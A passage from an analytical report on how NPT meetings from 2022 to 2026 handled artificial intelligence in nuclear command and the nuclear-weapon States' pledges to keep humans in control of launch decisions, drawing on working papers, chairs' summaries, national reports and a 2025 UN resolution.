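The summary records do not give a reason. In the committee's opening debate, the non-aligned parties, the Arab Group, the New Agenda Coalition and the European Union spoke about disarmament, security guarantees and Russia's nuclear threats, but not about who or what controls a launch. There is also little evidence of who proposed what. Reaching Critical Will lists ten papers of amendments for Main Committee II, which dealt with safeguards, under the names of the states that proposed them, but only the programmes of work and successive drafts for Main Committee I. According to Reaching Critical Will's *NPT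 News in Review, Vol. 17, No. 6*, the subsidiary body met without civil society observers, and delegations sent corrections in writing. Acheson (2022) reported in the next issue, *NPT News in Review, Vol. 17, No. 7*, that the nuclear-armed states were refusing new commitments and mostly sending their edits straight to the chair.

The most likely explanation is that a sentence covering all five nuclear-weapon States would have been a new commitment for China and Russia, and nobody pressed them hard to accept it. Action 37 fits this explanation. It has counterparts to the July paper's items on targeting, decision time and crisis communication, all subjects that the five states had endorsed in December 2021. It omits the July item on human control, which they had not endorsed in December. The sponsors had only offered that item for possible endorsement, and their condemnation of Russia made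 the paper a poor starting point for a text that needed Russia's consent.

The omission would have mattered if the parties had adopted the document, because action 38 would have called on the nuclear-weapon States to report at later meetings on the commitments in action 37. If those commitments had included human control, other governments could have regularly asked each of the five how it was keeping that promise. Under the actual text, they could have asked only about emerging technologies in general. Participants at a December 2022 meeting, summarised in Wilton Park's *Emerging technologies*, thought the NPT had so far given the subject little attention and should address it more deliberately.

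### Russia's objection

The document failed over the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in Ukraine. Russian forces had seized the plant in March 2022, and fighting continued near it during the conference. In paragraph 34 of the president's last text, the parties would have expressed "grave concern" about military activities at or near Ukraine's nuclear plants and about "the loss of control by the competent Ukrainian authorities". They would also have supported the International Atomic Energy Agency's efforts to gain access in paragraph 35, and repeated their concern about the plant's safety and security in paragraph 99. Action 50 stressed the "paramount importance" of ensuring control by Ukraine's authorities. None of these passages named Russia, but Russia was occupying the plant and could hardly accept that the Ukrainians were its proper operators. "Control" here means control of a civilian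 power station, not of nuclear weapons.

On 26 August the president asked whether the conference wished to adopt the substantive part of the draft. According to the NPT Review Conference's record of the final plenary, the Russian delegate, Belousov, replied that his country's main objection was to five paragraphs he called political. He said Russia had asked to amend them, not delete them, but nobody had taken up its wording. He did not identify the five, saying that the objection was well known. At least five paragraphs of WP.77 name Ukraine, and these may well be the ones he meant. Four cover its nuclear plants, and the fifth, paragraph 144, concerns the security assurances Ukraine received in 1994 when it joined the NPT. Belousov did not object to the passages on risk reduction.

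Belousov also denied that Russia stood alone, and claimed that many delegations opposed parts of the draft. This is partly true. Mukhatzhanova (2022), in *10th NPT Review Conference*, reports that most delegations were disappointed that the text had few new disarmament steps, but that every party except Russia was prepared to join the consensus. The Arms Control Association's *10th NPT Review Conference*, a separate article on safeguards and nuclear energy, identifies Russia as the only state that openly opposed adoption. Other states may have privately opposed it and been glad to let Russia take the blame, but no evidence shows that human control was among their reasons.

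WP.77 therefore has no more standing than any other working paper. The UN library catalogues a "final document" for the conference, but the second part of that publication (2022) is a 19-page list of the papers issued there. The previous Review Conference, in 2015, had also ended without agreement, and 2022 was the first time this had happened in two review cycles in a row. Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States had objected in 2015, and the latter two later sponsored the pledge.

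## Emerging technologies at the preparatory meetings, 2023 to 2025

Between the failed conference of 2022 and the one planned for 2026, the parties held three preparatory sessions, in Vienna, Geneva and New York. The clearest official reference to AI from these sessions is one sentence in the chair's summary of the 2024 Geneva session, where the chair reported that some states wanted the nuclear-weapon States to do more work on the risks of AI and cyberattack. The chair did not mention human control in the summary. France, the United Kingdom and the United States did not renew their 2022 pledge in a joint paper at Vienna or Geneva, and in New York they joined a statement on nuclear risk that did not include the pledge.

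It is hard to establish who pressed for language on technology and who resisted it. The Preparatory Committee's final report, reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, lists summary records only for the opening meetings, the general debates, the closing meetings and any others that took decisions, which leaves 28 meetings without one. The Committee held 29 meetings of substantive discussion, so most of the detailed argument about disarmament and risk probably has no official record of who said what. The remaining evidence is the working papers, joint statements, chairs' texts and records of a few formal meetings.

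The table lists the chairs' main texts and the main documents on nuclear risk. A request about AI in command and control would normally come under that heading.

| Session | Document | Issued by | Subject and standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vienna 2023 | Working paper on measures to reduce the "breadth of risks" | Austria and ten other states | Nuclear risks; binds nobody |
| Vienna 2023 | PC.I/WP.30 | China | Nuclear risk reduction, including a call to halt a global missile defence system; binds nobody |
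| Vienna 2023 | PC.I/CRP.3, 10 August | Chair | Draft factual summary; left off the official list of working papers |
| Geneva 2024 | PC.II/WP.2 | New Agenda Coalition (six states) | Failure to disarm as a source of nuclear risk; binds nobody |
| Geneva 2024 | PC.II/WP.13 | Stockholm Initiative (14 states) | Steps towards a successful review cycle; binds nobody |
| Geneva 2024 | PC.II/WP.16 | Austria and ten other states | Same title as in 2023; binds nobody |
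| Geneva 2024 | PC.II/WP.44, 5 August | Chair | Summary with one sentence on AI and none on human control; the chair's own paper |
| New York 2025 | CRP.4, 5 May, and Rev.1, 8 May | Chair | Draft recommendations to the Review Conference; not adopted |
| New York 2025 | Joint statement, 9 May | 35 states, including France, the United Kingdom and the United States | Reducing the risk of nuclear conflict; no mention of AI or human control |

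### Vienna, 2023

Jarmo Viinanen of Finland chaired the first session, from 31 July to 11 August 2023. Of the five nuclear-weapon States, only China submitted a paper devoted to risk reduction. According to the NPT Preparatory Committee's *Summary record of the 16th meeting* (2024), Chinese delegate Shen Jian recalled a year later that China's requests in the paper and an accompanying statement had included a call for another party to halt the deployment of a global missile defence system. He did not name the party, but the United States is the obvious candidate.

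China's request makes sense for a country with far fewer warheads than the United States. If an adversary struck first and could then shoot down most of China's surviving missiles, China would have little left to deter it with and might feel pressure to fire early in a crisis. On this view, the danger comes from the other side's capabilities. In July 2022, by contrast, France, the United Kingdom and the United States had offered a list of good practices for managing their own forces. An American promise to keep people in control of every launch would not address China's complaint, because a missile defence system can threaten China's deterrent however carefully people supervise it.

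In 2023 Austria submitted another paper on nuclear risk. In its 2022 paper, it and sixteen other states had argued that automation made error and fast escalation more likely. Reaching Critical Will's *Working papers submitted to the 2023 NPT Preparatory Committee* lists ten co-sponsors for the 2023 paper: Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica, Ecuador, Kiribati, Liechtenstein, Malta, Mexico, San Marino and Thailand. Its title refers to measures to reduce nuclear risks and to avoid increasing them. The title does not mention automation, but the paper may still discuss it, since the 2022 paper did so without mentioning it in the title.

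The three sponsors of the pledge submitted papers on other subjects at the session. France, alone or with others, submitted papers on nuclear energy, nuclear safety, the use of nuclear techniques in heritage science and the discussion of national reports. The United Kingdom and the United States joined group papers on export procedures, nuclear forensics, peaceful uses and North Korea. Reaching Critical Will's list contains no joint paper by the three on risk or the control of nuclear weapons. They may have repeated the pledge in speeches, but they did not submit it again as a text for other states to adopt.

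Iran, with support from Russia and Syria, had Viinanen's draft factual summary, dated 10 August, kept out of the list of working papers in the session's report. The summary is also missing from Reaching Critical Will's list, which does include a separate paper with the chair's reflections on topics for the next session.

Delegations remembered the summary even though it had been kept off the list. At Geneva a year later, Egypt's delegate cited it by its symbol as a model. He wanted the 2024 chair to leave out a criticism of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, a separate treaty in force since 2021 that bans the weapons outright. He pointed out that the 2023 draft had avoided such language in the interest of consensus. Mexico's delegate also complained that the new text reversed progress made at the first session. A text with no agreed status could still serve as a benchmark for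 the next draft, at least for delegations that liked it. This gave supporters of language on technology a reason to want a sentence in a chair's text even when nobody expected the Committee to adopt the text.

### Geneva, 2024: the working papers

In May 2024, less than three months before the second session, US State Department official Paul Dean publicly urged China and Russia to match the declarations by France, the United Kingdom and the United States that only humans would decide on the use of nuclear weapons. The three Western states did not submit a joint paper on the pledge in Geneva. Reaching Critical Will's *Working papers submitted to the 2024 NPT Preparatory Committee* has 44 entries, and none of their titles mentions AI, cyber threats or emerging technologies.

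France submitted four papers of its own: two on nuclear energy, one on safety and security, and one on the nuclear test ban treaty. The title of the test ban paper describes France as "an exemplary nuclear-weapon State". France could have described itself in the same way on human control, but none of the four papers was on that subject. The United States wrote on procedures for the review process and, with Switzerland, on verifying disarmament. China submitted papers on no-first-use, security assurances, nuclear arms control, and the plan by Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States for nuclear-powered submarines. Russia is named only as one of the many members of a committee on export procedures.

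Two groups that had raised technology in 2022 submitted papers again. The paper from Austria's group had eleven sponsors, the same number as in 2023, but Ireland and Paraguay had replaced Liechtenstein and Malta. The Stockholm Initiative, which had named AI and machine learning in its 2022 paper on risk reduction, submitted a more general paper called "Stepping up efforts". Fourteen states sponsored it, compared with 31 for the 2022 paper.

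The New Agenda Coalition's paper, WP.2, took a different position from both. Its title attributes "unprecedented levels of nuclear risk" partly to the nuclear-weapon States' failure to disarm. If that is correct, a rule about who controls the weapons would leave this underlying cause of the risk unaddressed.

### The sentence on AI in the 2024 chair's summary

Akan Rakhmetullin of Kazakhstan, who chaired the Geneva session, issued his summary as WP.44 on 5 August, three days after the session closed. The NPT Preparatory Committee's *Chair's summary* (2024) mentions AI in the second sentence of paragraph 23, out of 152 paragraphs. There Rakhmetullin recorded that some parties supported further risk-reduction work by the nuclear-weapon States to address the danger that emerging technology, "such as artificial intelligence and offensive cybercapabilities", could "multiply nuclear risks".

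The request for "further work" is addressed only to the nuclear-weapon States and has no deadline. The work could mean research, talks among the five or new safeguards. AI and offensive cyber capabilities appear together as sources of danger, although they raise different problems. A state has every reason to guard its command system against an adversary's cyberattack, but it may choose to install AI because it hopes for faster or better warning.

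A nuclear-weapon State could fairly claim to have worked on AI and cyber risks, as the states in paragraph 23 wanted, and still break a promise to keep humans in control of executing a launch decision. For example, it could automate the transmission of launch orders so that no officer could halt one, while spending heavily to protect the software from intruders.

The 2022 draft, which was not adopted, would have committed the five nuclear-weapon States to discuss the implications of emerging technologies. The 2024 sentence is more specific because it names AI, but it is the chair's account of what some delegations wanted rather than a commitment by those States.

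Paragraph 16 also mentions technology, but as part of a different argument. Some parties called for a "paradigm shift" in how states discuss nuclear deterrence. They wanted more attention to its risks, including "the unknown impact of new and disruptive technologies", relative to its supposed benefits. For them, uncertainty about technology was a reason to doubt deterrence itself, while in paragraph 23 it is a reason for the nuclear-weapon States to manage their forces better. A promise of human control addresses the need for better management but does little to resolve the doubt about deterrence, since a person in full control may still misjudge an adversary. Rakhmetullin followed the call for a paradigm shift with one state's view that deterrence served "peace, security and stability".

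The source of the AI sentence is uncertain. Paragraphs 20 and 21 of the summary closely match a joint statement on nuclear risk that the Philippines delivered in 2025, including the phrase "concrete, credible and practical" and a long reference to the five leaders' statement of January 2022. The signatories described the 2025 statement as building on one they had made at Geneva, so Rakhmetullin probably took the paragraphs from the Geneva version. But the 2025 statement has nothing like the AI sentence, which is closer to the Stockholm Initiative's request of 2022, which also asked the five to keep cyber tools and AI from worsening nuclear risks. The most likely source is therefore a member of that group or a state with similar views. Kazakhstan was among the 14 sponsors of the group's 2024 paper, though this does not prove that the chair favoured the wording.

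Rakhmetullin's second paper, "Towards 2026", reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, lists twelve points that he hoped could help the parties find common ground. He discussed disarmament, safeguards, security assurances, the Middle East and civility in debate. He mentioned technological change only in general terms, as something the treaty had adapted to, and new technological challenges only in connection with nuclear inspections. He did not include AI in nuclear command or human control. The subject was therefore prominent enough to record, but the chair did not judge it to be one of the points on which agreement was most worth seeking.

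### What delegations said on the last day in Geneva

The record of the meeting on 2 August 2024 is the best evidence of how delegations received the summary. Rakhmetullin sent out a first draft on the evening of 31 July. The UN building was closed the next day, so he consulted the regional groups separately and circulated a revised draft early on the morning of 2 August. The meeting lasted just over two hours. Eighteen delegations spoke, two of them on behalf of groups, and nobody mentioned AI, cyber threats or human control.

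Most speakers objected that the revision had weakened the passages on disarmament. Egypt's delegate, Hassan, described a familiar pattern in which a chair offered a balanced draft, the nuclear-weapon States pressed for changes in private, and the revised text reached the floor with "massive rollbacks" of disarmament commitments. The states without nuclear weapons then complained while the others "looked on comfortably". France, the United Kingdom and the United States did not speak at the meeting, which fits his account. They may already have sent the chair all the changes they wanted, so their silence is little evidence of their attitude to the sentence on AI.

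Russia's delegate, Kondratenkov, wanted to remove passages on Ukraine's nuclear plants and change those on Syria, Iran and North Korea. China's delegate, Shen Jian, asked for fuller treatment of China's views on missile defence, submarines and the Korean peninsula. Neither took up the call the United States had made in May or objected to the sentence on AI.

That sentence was very probably in the draft they had. The paragraph numbers that speakers cited on 2 August are consistently one lower than those of the matching passages in WP.44, which would put the AI sentence in paragraph 22 of the revised draft. Shen commented on paragraph 21, and the Egyptian and Iranian delegates on paragraph 25, so several delegations had read that part of the text closely.

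At most, this suggests that no delegation thought the sentence worth arguing over. It required nothing of the five nuclear-weapon states and was not going to become agreed text. Delegations had a few minutes each to speak on a document they had received that morning, and they had more urgent complaints. Even Austria's delegate, Kmentt, whose government had been warning about automation since 2022, used his time on the prohibition treaty, the humanitarian effects of nuclear weapons and the war in Ukraine.

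The match in numbering also shows that Rakhmetullin based his final paper on the revised draft. Egypt, Mexico and New Zealand had asked him to return to the first draft if he issued the summary under his own authority. He kept most of the passages they had objected to, including the view that the prohibition treaty was not an "effective measure" for disarmament.

Throughout the revision, Rakhmetullin had attributed views to "many", "some" or "one" of the parties. That morning, Kmentt complained that a point credited to "some States" had come from only one, and Shen complained that a call to reduce the role of nuclear weapons, credited to one state, had come from many. If both were right, the phrase "some States parties" in paragraph 23 cannot show how widely the concern about AI was shared.

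### Responsibility, deterrence and reporting

Several objections raised in Geneva to passages on other subjects would also affect a future sentence on human control. Ireland and New Zealand criticised a passage on nuclear rhetoric, rejecting any language that divided nuclear threats into "responsible" and "irresponsible" ones because all nuclear threats are unacceptable to them. The word "irresponsible" nevertheless stayed in the final paper. The 2022 pledge came from a paper about "responsible practices", in which the three sponsors contrasted their own conduct with Russia's. To satisfy Ireland and New Zealand, a sentence on human control would probably have to bind every nuclear-weapon State without praising any of them.

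Mexico's delegate argued that nuclear deterrence policies were outside the scope of the NPT and should not appear in its documents. Taken literally, this would count against a sentence on human control, which concerns how a state operates its deterrent. But Mexico had also co-sponsored Austria's papers on nuclear risk, and the 2022 version asked nuclear-armed states to give up launching on warning. Mexico seems to have objected to text that justified deterrence, and would more easily accept a limit on how nuclear-armed states behave.

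A third dispute concerned what the nuclear-weapon States should report. Even a firm promise of human control is of limited use if nobody can ask how a government keeps it. Paragraph 151 of the summary lists nine items that many parties suggested for such reports, including numbers of warheads, modernisation plans, doctrine and alert levels. Item (f) covers measures against "unintended, unauthorized or accidental use". None of the nine covers automation or who controls which step of a nuclear decision.

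A government could describe its use of AI under item (f), but it could also omit it. A launch that a leader orders because of a false alarm is neither accidental nor unauthorised, so most readers of item (f) would accept a report that covered locks, codes and procedures against unauthorised launch but not warning software.

The NPT Preparatory Committee's summary also records, in paragraph 47, that some nuclear-weapon States reserved the right to decide how much openness their security allowed. Iran's delegate, Balouji, called it "totally unacceptable" for those states alone to make that decision. Both positions are hard to apply to human control. A state that published exactly where people can intervene in its command system might help an enemy disrupt it, but if it published nothing, other states would have to take its word that people were in control.

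### From the Biden–Xi understanding to New York

In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping jointly affirmed the need to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. China gave the United States part of what Dean had asked for in May, but the understanding did not include Russia or cover the steps that inform or carry out the decision. With China's affirmation, four of the five nuclear-weapon States had publicly committed to human control in some form by the time the parties met in New York on 28 April 2025.

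By then the United States had a new administration with other priorities for the session. In *Divisions Among Nuclear States Mar NPT Meeting*, a short news report for the Arms Control Association's magazine, Kuramitsu, Shetty and Kimball (2025) describe a less senior American delegation than in earlier years. Its head, Paul Watzlavick, repeated that President Trump was ready to talk to China and Russia about "denuclearization" and contrasted American openness about warhead numbers with China's "opaque" build-up. Kuramitsu and colleagues report several concerns from the debate, including the war in Ukraine, China's arsenal, American weapons in Europe, Russian weapons in Belarus and nuclear testing. They mention no concerns about AI, though their article is not a full record of the debate.

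On the last day, 9 May, the Philippines delivered the joint statement on reducing the risk of nuclear conflict. Its 35 signatories included France, the United Kingdom and the United States. Brazil, Ireland and Mexico also signed, although they belong to the New Agenda Coalition, which had been among the most sceptical of risk reduction. In a concession to these three, the signatories agreed that risk reduction was "in no way a substitute" for disarmament and must not distract from it. Four sponsors of Austria's 2024 paper and ten of the 14 Stockholm Initiative sponsors from that year also signed.

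The text, which the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies reprints in full, does not mention human control, AI or any other technology. The measures it names are communication and transparency, restraint in doctrine and deployment, assurances to states without nuclear weapons, and arms control talks. A coalition of this sort could have broadened support for human control beyond its three original sponsors.

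The choice of precedents is more surprising. To show that all five nuclear-weapon States had accepted the need to reduce risk, the signatories cited the leaders' statement of January 2022 and the five states' working paper of December 2021. They did not cite the July 2022 paper, although the three states that wrote it were all signing, or the Biden–Xi understanding of November 2024. They probably wanted to hold China and Russia to texts that both had endorsed. Neither had signed the July paper, and Russia had no part in the Biden–Xi understanding. But neither document they cited mentions human control, so a statement based on them gave it no support.

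Another joint statement at the session, on teaching the public about disarmament, did mention AI. Japan delivered it for 94 states, including the United Kingdom but not France or the United States. The states noted that AI had changed how people find and absorb information, and urged educators to adapt. Of the five joint statements from New York that the James Martin Center reprinted, only this one mentions AI.

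France and the United Kingdom also submitted national reports, according to Reaching Critical Will's *National reports submitted to the 2025 NPT Preparatory Committee*. The French report covered 2022 to 2026, and the British one was a draft. Governments usually restate their own nuclear policies in such reports. In doing so, they are not asking other states to adopt those policies, and the Committee does not have to take a position on them.

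### The draft recommendations of 2025

Unlike the first two sessions, the third was supposed to make every effort to produce consensus recommendations for the Review Conference, as the parties had agreed in 2000. Such recommendations would not have bound the conference, but they would have given its president wording that all the parties present had already accepted.

The chair, Harold Agyeman of Ghana, worked on two texts at once. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 NPT Preparatory Committee* lists a draft set of substantive recommendations (CRP.4) and a draft decision on improving the review process (CRP.3). Both are dated 5 May, and he revised both on 8 May, the day before the session ended.

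Diplomats told Kuramitsu and colleagues that the decision on the review process came close to consensus. It failed on the final day, after disputes broke out among some of the nuclear-weapon States, including China, and its failure ended efforts to agree on the recommendations. The Committee never accepted or rejected the recommendations sentence by sentence, so the lack of agreement does not show that any State opposed their content on risk or technology. In 2022, a dispute over a different issue had also blocked the whole text.

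The collapse also affected reporting. In 2023 the chair of a working group on the review process had proposed a standard reporting form that would include measures against unintended, unauthorised or accidental use. Agyeman's opening paper of 25 April 2025 kept the idea of a standard form but dropped the list of items, and with it the express mention of these measures. He proposed only that the form build on headings from 2013 "without prejudice to national security".

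On 9 May, 58 states led by Ireland again asked for standard and comparable information and for discussion of the reports at NPT meetings. None of the five nuclear-weapon States joined them. There was no decision on the review process, so the form remained a proposal.

The Committee held its final negotiations "behind closed doors", according to Reaching Critical Will's *NPT Preparatory Committee concludes without adopting recommendations* (2025). It then agreed on the dates and place of the Review Conference, on Viet Nam's presidency and on a procedural report, but put off the question of a final document until the conference. The president would therefore begin in April 2026 without any agreed wording on risk reduction, AI or human control. The Committee also recommended that Agyeman, the chair of its third session, lead Main Committee I, where the drafting on disarmament would begin.

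## Positions on the eve of the 2026 Review Conference

When the Eleventh Review Conference opened in New York on 27 April 2026, all five nuclear-weapon States had publicly claimed to keep some form of human control over their nuclear weapons. Russia was the last to do so, in its national report to the conference. But in December 2025, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States had voted against a UN resolution demanding human control, and China had abstained. It was therefore unclear whether any of the five would accept the principle in a text written partly by other governments.

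### Russia's national report

The 2010 Review Conference called on all parties to submit national reports, and on the nuclear-weapon States in particular to report on their disarmament efforts. Much of Russia's report repeats published doctrine, according to *Messages from Moscow*, a commentary in the newsletter Strategic Simplicity, but one passage seems to be new. After noting that its president takes the decision to use nuclear weapons, Russia claimed to ensure at all times "decisive human involvement and judgment in the field of nuclear weapons", with its top military and political leaders keeping "strict control". It added that this approach remains "an absolute constant" whatever the progress of technology.

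Kommersant's *МИД*, a Russian newspaper item that quotes the passage in the original, had a headline about "human control" over nuclear weapons. In the passage, Russia promised human involvement and judgement but did not use that phrase. It used "control" only for the top leadership's authority over the weapons, which excludes field commanders and allies as much as machines. Russia made a similar point elsewhere in the report when it defended its deployment of nuclear weapons in Belarus, insisting that control over them is centralised and "not transferred to anyone".

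Russia referred to "judgment", a word that France, the United Kingdom and the United States did not use in their 2022 pledge. Judgment requires somebody to weigh whether a launch is right, not only to take part in it. The Russian word translated as "decisive" strengthens the wording further, because it means that the human contribution settles the matter. However, Russia did not specify which steps require judgment. "In the field of nuclear weapons" could cover everything from the first radar signal to the launch crew, or only the president's decision. Russia was also describing its current practice, whereas the three Western governments had at least used the future tense.

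The United States had publicly asked Russia for a declaration of this kind in May 2024. *Messages from Moscow* treats the passage as encouraging and as a sign that the parties might agree on human control in 2026. The rest of the Russian report is less encouraging. Russia argued that measures to reduce nuclear risk depend on the wider security situation and could achieve nothing at present, and it refused to pursue them within the group of five. It also warned that "an ill-considered policy" on transparency could increase strategic risks. A government with these views might accept a sentence praising existing practice but would probably resist any duty to explain that practice to others.

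### What the other four had on paper

China and the United States had not submitted national reports when *Messages from Moscow* appeared. China's nearest equivalent was a white paper on arms control from November 2025. In a sentence quoted by the Arms Control Association, China called it essential to keep "all relevant weapons systems" under human control in order "to prevent unauthorized actions", and to leave the final responsibility with people. This covers more systems than the understanding Biden and Xi reached a year earlier, which concerned only the decision to use nuclear weapons. However, the stated aim does not cover a launch that a leader orders because of a false alarm, since that launch would be authorised.

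France submitted its 38-page report in March 2025, more than a year before the conference (France 2025). In it, the French government recalled the 2022 pledge, but the General Assembly had not yet taken up AI in nuclear command. France has since become less open about its forces and, according to *Messages from Moscow*, recently stopped publishing even an upper limit on the size of its arsenal.

The UK Government published its *UK National Report for the 11th Review Conference* (2026) on 26 February, using a format that the five nuclear-weapon states had adopted in 2013, nine years before the pledge. The report's summary emphasises transparency and accountability. The government last issued a joint statement on human control in October 2025, when it repeated the pledge with France and the United States. The American national report, in which the United States promised to keep a human "in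 the loop", came later.

| State | National report before the conference | Wording on human control | Vote on the 2025 resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | None when *Messages from Moscow* appeared | "all relevant weapons systems are under human control" (white paper, November 2025) | Abstained |
| France | March 2025 | 2022 pledge, repeated in October 2025 | Against |
| Russia | 2026 | "decisive human involvement and judgment" (national report) | Against |
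| United Kingdom | February 2026 | 2022 pledge, repeated in October 2025 | Against |
| United States | None when *Messages from Moscow* appeared | 2022 pledge, repeated in October 2025 | Against |

Britain was also chairing the "P5 process", the talks among the five nuclear-weapon States. According to British Pugwash (2026), a group concerned with the dangers of nuclear weapons, participants at a parliamentary forum in March 2026 heard that Britain could support work on AI and emerging technologies, "particularly to maintain human control over nuclear operations". As chair, Britain would have been well placed to seek shared wording on human control from the five. But *10 Issues to Watch in the 2026 Review Conference*, a guide by Elbahtimy written just before the conference, describes the P5 process as paralysed and unable to agree on even minimal measures.

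### The General Assembly resolution of 2025

Mexico began consultations on a resolution in July 2025 and submitted it on 16 October with Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati and Malta, according to the UN General Assembly's record of the draft. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, points out that it was the Assembly's first attempt to address AI in nuclear command and control. In paragraph 1 the Assembly "demands" that, until nuclear weapons are eliminated, "human control and oversight is maintained" over their command, control and communications systems, with or without AI. In paragraph 2 it urges nuclear-weapon States to publish policies that affirm this and put it into practice, and to rule out systems that "autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". The First Committee, which handles disarmament, approved the text by 115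 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions, according to Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*. The full Assembly then voted 118 to 9 in favour. According to the United Nations, six of the nine opponents have nuclear weapons themselves: the United States, the United Kingdom, Russia, France, Israel and North Korea. Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic also voted against. The remaining nuclear-armed states, China, India and Pakistan, abstained, so no state with nuclear weapons voted in favour.

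The resolution uses the verb "demands", but an Assembly resolution of this kind is not legally binding. Mexico also told the committee that the text created no new process and would cost nothing. The sponsors included the words "pending the total elimination of nuclear weapons" in each of the first three operative paragraphs, which allowed states that reject nuclear weapons altogether to demand human control without accepting that anyone should keep them.

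Russia explained its opposition on 30 October, the day before the committee voted. According to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025), an automatic and unofficial transcript, the Russian delegate thought it counterproductive to separate AI in nuclear systems from the wider question of strategic stability, meaning the balance of forces that discourages either side from striking first. He wanted the discussion held mainly among nuclear-armed states because the subject is so sensitive. He also called the resolution premature, arguing that states had not agreed on what "artificial intelligence" or "human control" means, so any commitment would be speculative and open to many interpretations.

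His point about definitions is fair. Two states could both promise human control and mean very different things, as the word "critical" in the 2022 pledge shows. But Russia made its own declaration in its national report without defining "involvement" or "judgment". It may be more comfortable with undefined terms when it chooses them itself and nobody else has a claim to interpret them. The passage in its report does not use the phrase "human control", which is consistent with this.

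### Did the three sponsors of the pledge contradict themselves?

On 31 October, after the vote, France explained on behalf of itself, the United Kingdom and the United States why they had opposed the resolution. The only reason it gave was that the resolution did not "sufficiently reflect the potential benefits" of AI applications. In the next sentence it repeated the 2022 pledge, including the words about "informing and executing" decisions, making clear to the committee that the three governments had not abandoned their policy.

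The text partly supports their complaint. In the preamble the Assembly warns of malfunction, intrusion, biased data and "hallucinations", false outputs that an AI system presents as fact. It also mentions opportunities, but mainly for verifying disarmament and making it more transparent. It does not consider whether AI could help officers spot a false alarm or make better-informed decisions, although the British defence ministry had suggested in 2022 that AI might reduce miscalculation.

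However, Australia made almost the same complaint and voted for the resolution. Its delegate wanted more balance and more on the opportunities of AI, but thought the text sent an important signal about human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The three governments that voted against it could have abstained if balance was their only objection, so they probably had others that they did not state.

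The General Assembly's resolution went further than the 2022 pledge by France, the United Kingdom and the United States. The three had promised human control of "all actions critical to" a nuclear decision, which left each of them free to decide what was critical. The Assembly demanded human control and oversight of whole systems, without that qualification. A government could exclude software that reroutes messages around a damaged cable from the pledge as not critical, but under the resolution it would have to show that people control and oversee the software, if only by setting its limits in advance. The Assembly also asked governments to publish how they apply the principle, while British ministers already decline to discuss the details of nuclear command and control. This request was mild, however, because the Assembly made reports to other forums voluntary and "without prejudice to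 national security".

The American government also objected more broadly to the UN setting any rules on AI. France and the United Kingdom seem not to have shared this objection. According to Klare, only Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against a separate First Committee resolution on military AI in general. France and the United Kingdom therefore more likely objected to the nuclear resolution itself or to its subject.

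The evidence suggests that the three states' 2025 vote did not contradict their pledge, which concerned their own forces. The vote is harder to reconcile with the offer they made alongside the pledge in July 2022, when they listed human control among the elements that a Review Conference "could endorse". In 2025 a large majority of states endorsed something close to that principle, and the three voted against it. They may have been willing to accept the principle in a UN or NPT text only in their own words or as a description of what they already do. A draft closer to their 2022 wording would better test whether they still meant the offer.

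### What the working papers asked for

*Messages from Moscow* identifies requests for human control in conference working papers from the Non-Aligned Movement, the New Agenda Coalition and Brazil. Together they gave the idea much wider backing than it had in 2022, when three nuclear-armed governments proposed it and no group of states without nuclear weapons took it up. In 2024 the New Agenda Coalition had attributed nuclear risk to the failure to disarm, but that position is compatible with requesting human control if such control is a temporary safeguard, as in Mexico's resolution.

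The New Agenda Coalition and the Non-Aligned Movement still disagreed with Russia about when progress was possible. In its 2026 paper, the Coalition refused to make disarmament wait for "a speculative state of 'strategic stability'", and the Movement rejected preconditions of any kind. Russia had cited strategic stability as its reason for not addressing AI in nuclear systems separately. A sentence that both sides could accept would have to leave open whether human control was a first step towards disarmament or part of a larger negotiation among nuclear-armed states.

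Support for pledges of human control was less visible in the paper that came closest to a ready-made final document, the Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Initiative's *Recommendations for consideration by the 2026 Review Conference* (WP.32), dated 25 March 2026. It has twelve sponsors: Australia, Canada, Chile, Germany, Japan, Mexico, the Netherlands, Nigeria, the Philippines, Poland, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. They wrote most of it as text that the conference could adopt, but did not mention AI or human control in the part on nuclear risk.

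The nearest item is paragraph 28.8, "Minimizing vulnerabilities related to potentially disruptive new technologies and cyber capacities". The conference would recognise it as one of eleven relevant subjects and encourage "further work", but no government would have to act on it by a particular date. The wording closely follows a committee draft of 12 August 2022 from that year's failed conference. The twelve sponsors left out that draft's proposed commitment by the nuclear-weapon States to avoid actions that could increase nuclear risk through new technology.

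The twelve sponsors also did not ask the nuclear-weapon States to report their rules on human control. In paragraph 13, they asked for figures on warheads, delivery vehicles and nuclear material, and for information on "measures taken for risk reduction", under which a government could describe those rules. They also wanted nuclear doctrines to be public (paragraph 6.4), which could help other states compare what each government promises.

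The twelve did not necessarily oppose human control. Mexico had written the General Assembly resolution, and Australia had spoken in its favour. The sponsors explained that they had based their recommendations largely on earlier working papers. The subjects they listed from the latest cycle were transparency, the review process, the test ban, nuclear material, education and peaceful uses, but not AI. Drawing on past positions makes a group slow to take up a new subject, even when some of its members care about it.

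None of the first fifteen working papers on the official list kept by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, has AI, emerging technologies or human control in its title. Britain submitted two of them, on good practice in peaceful uses and on nuclear regulation, and a third with Australia and the United States, on nuclear-powered submarines. WP.12, which has several sponsors, is on reducing the risk of nuclear conflict. The 2025 joint statement on the same subject did not mention human control.

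### Whether the NPT should deal with AI

Campaigners and analysts gave different reasons for putting emerging technologies on the agenda. The doctors' campaign group IPPNW stressed the danger, and its *NPT RevCon 2026 recommendations* (2026) listed AI in nuclear command and control as a "threat multiplier", along with cyberwarfare and the climate crisis. Several governments had made similar arguments at the 2025 preparatory session, where Thailand warned that AI in nuclear command risked "catastrophic escalation" and Brazil thought it made nuclear use more likely.

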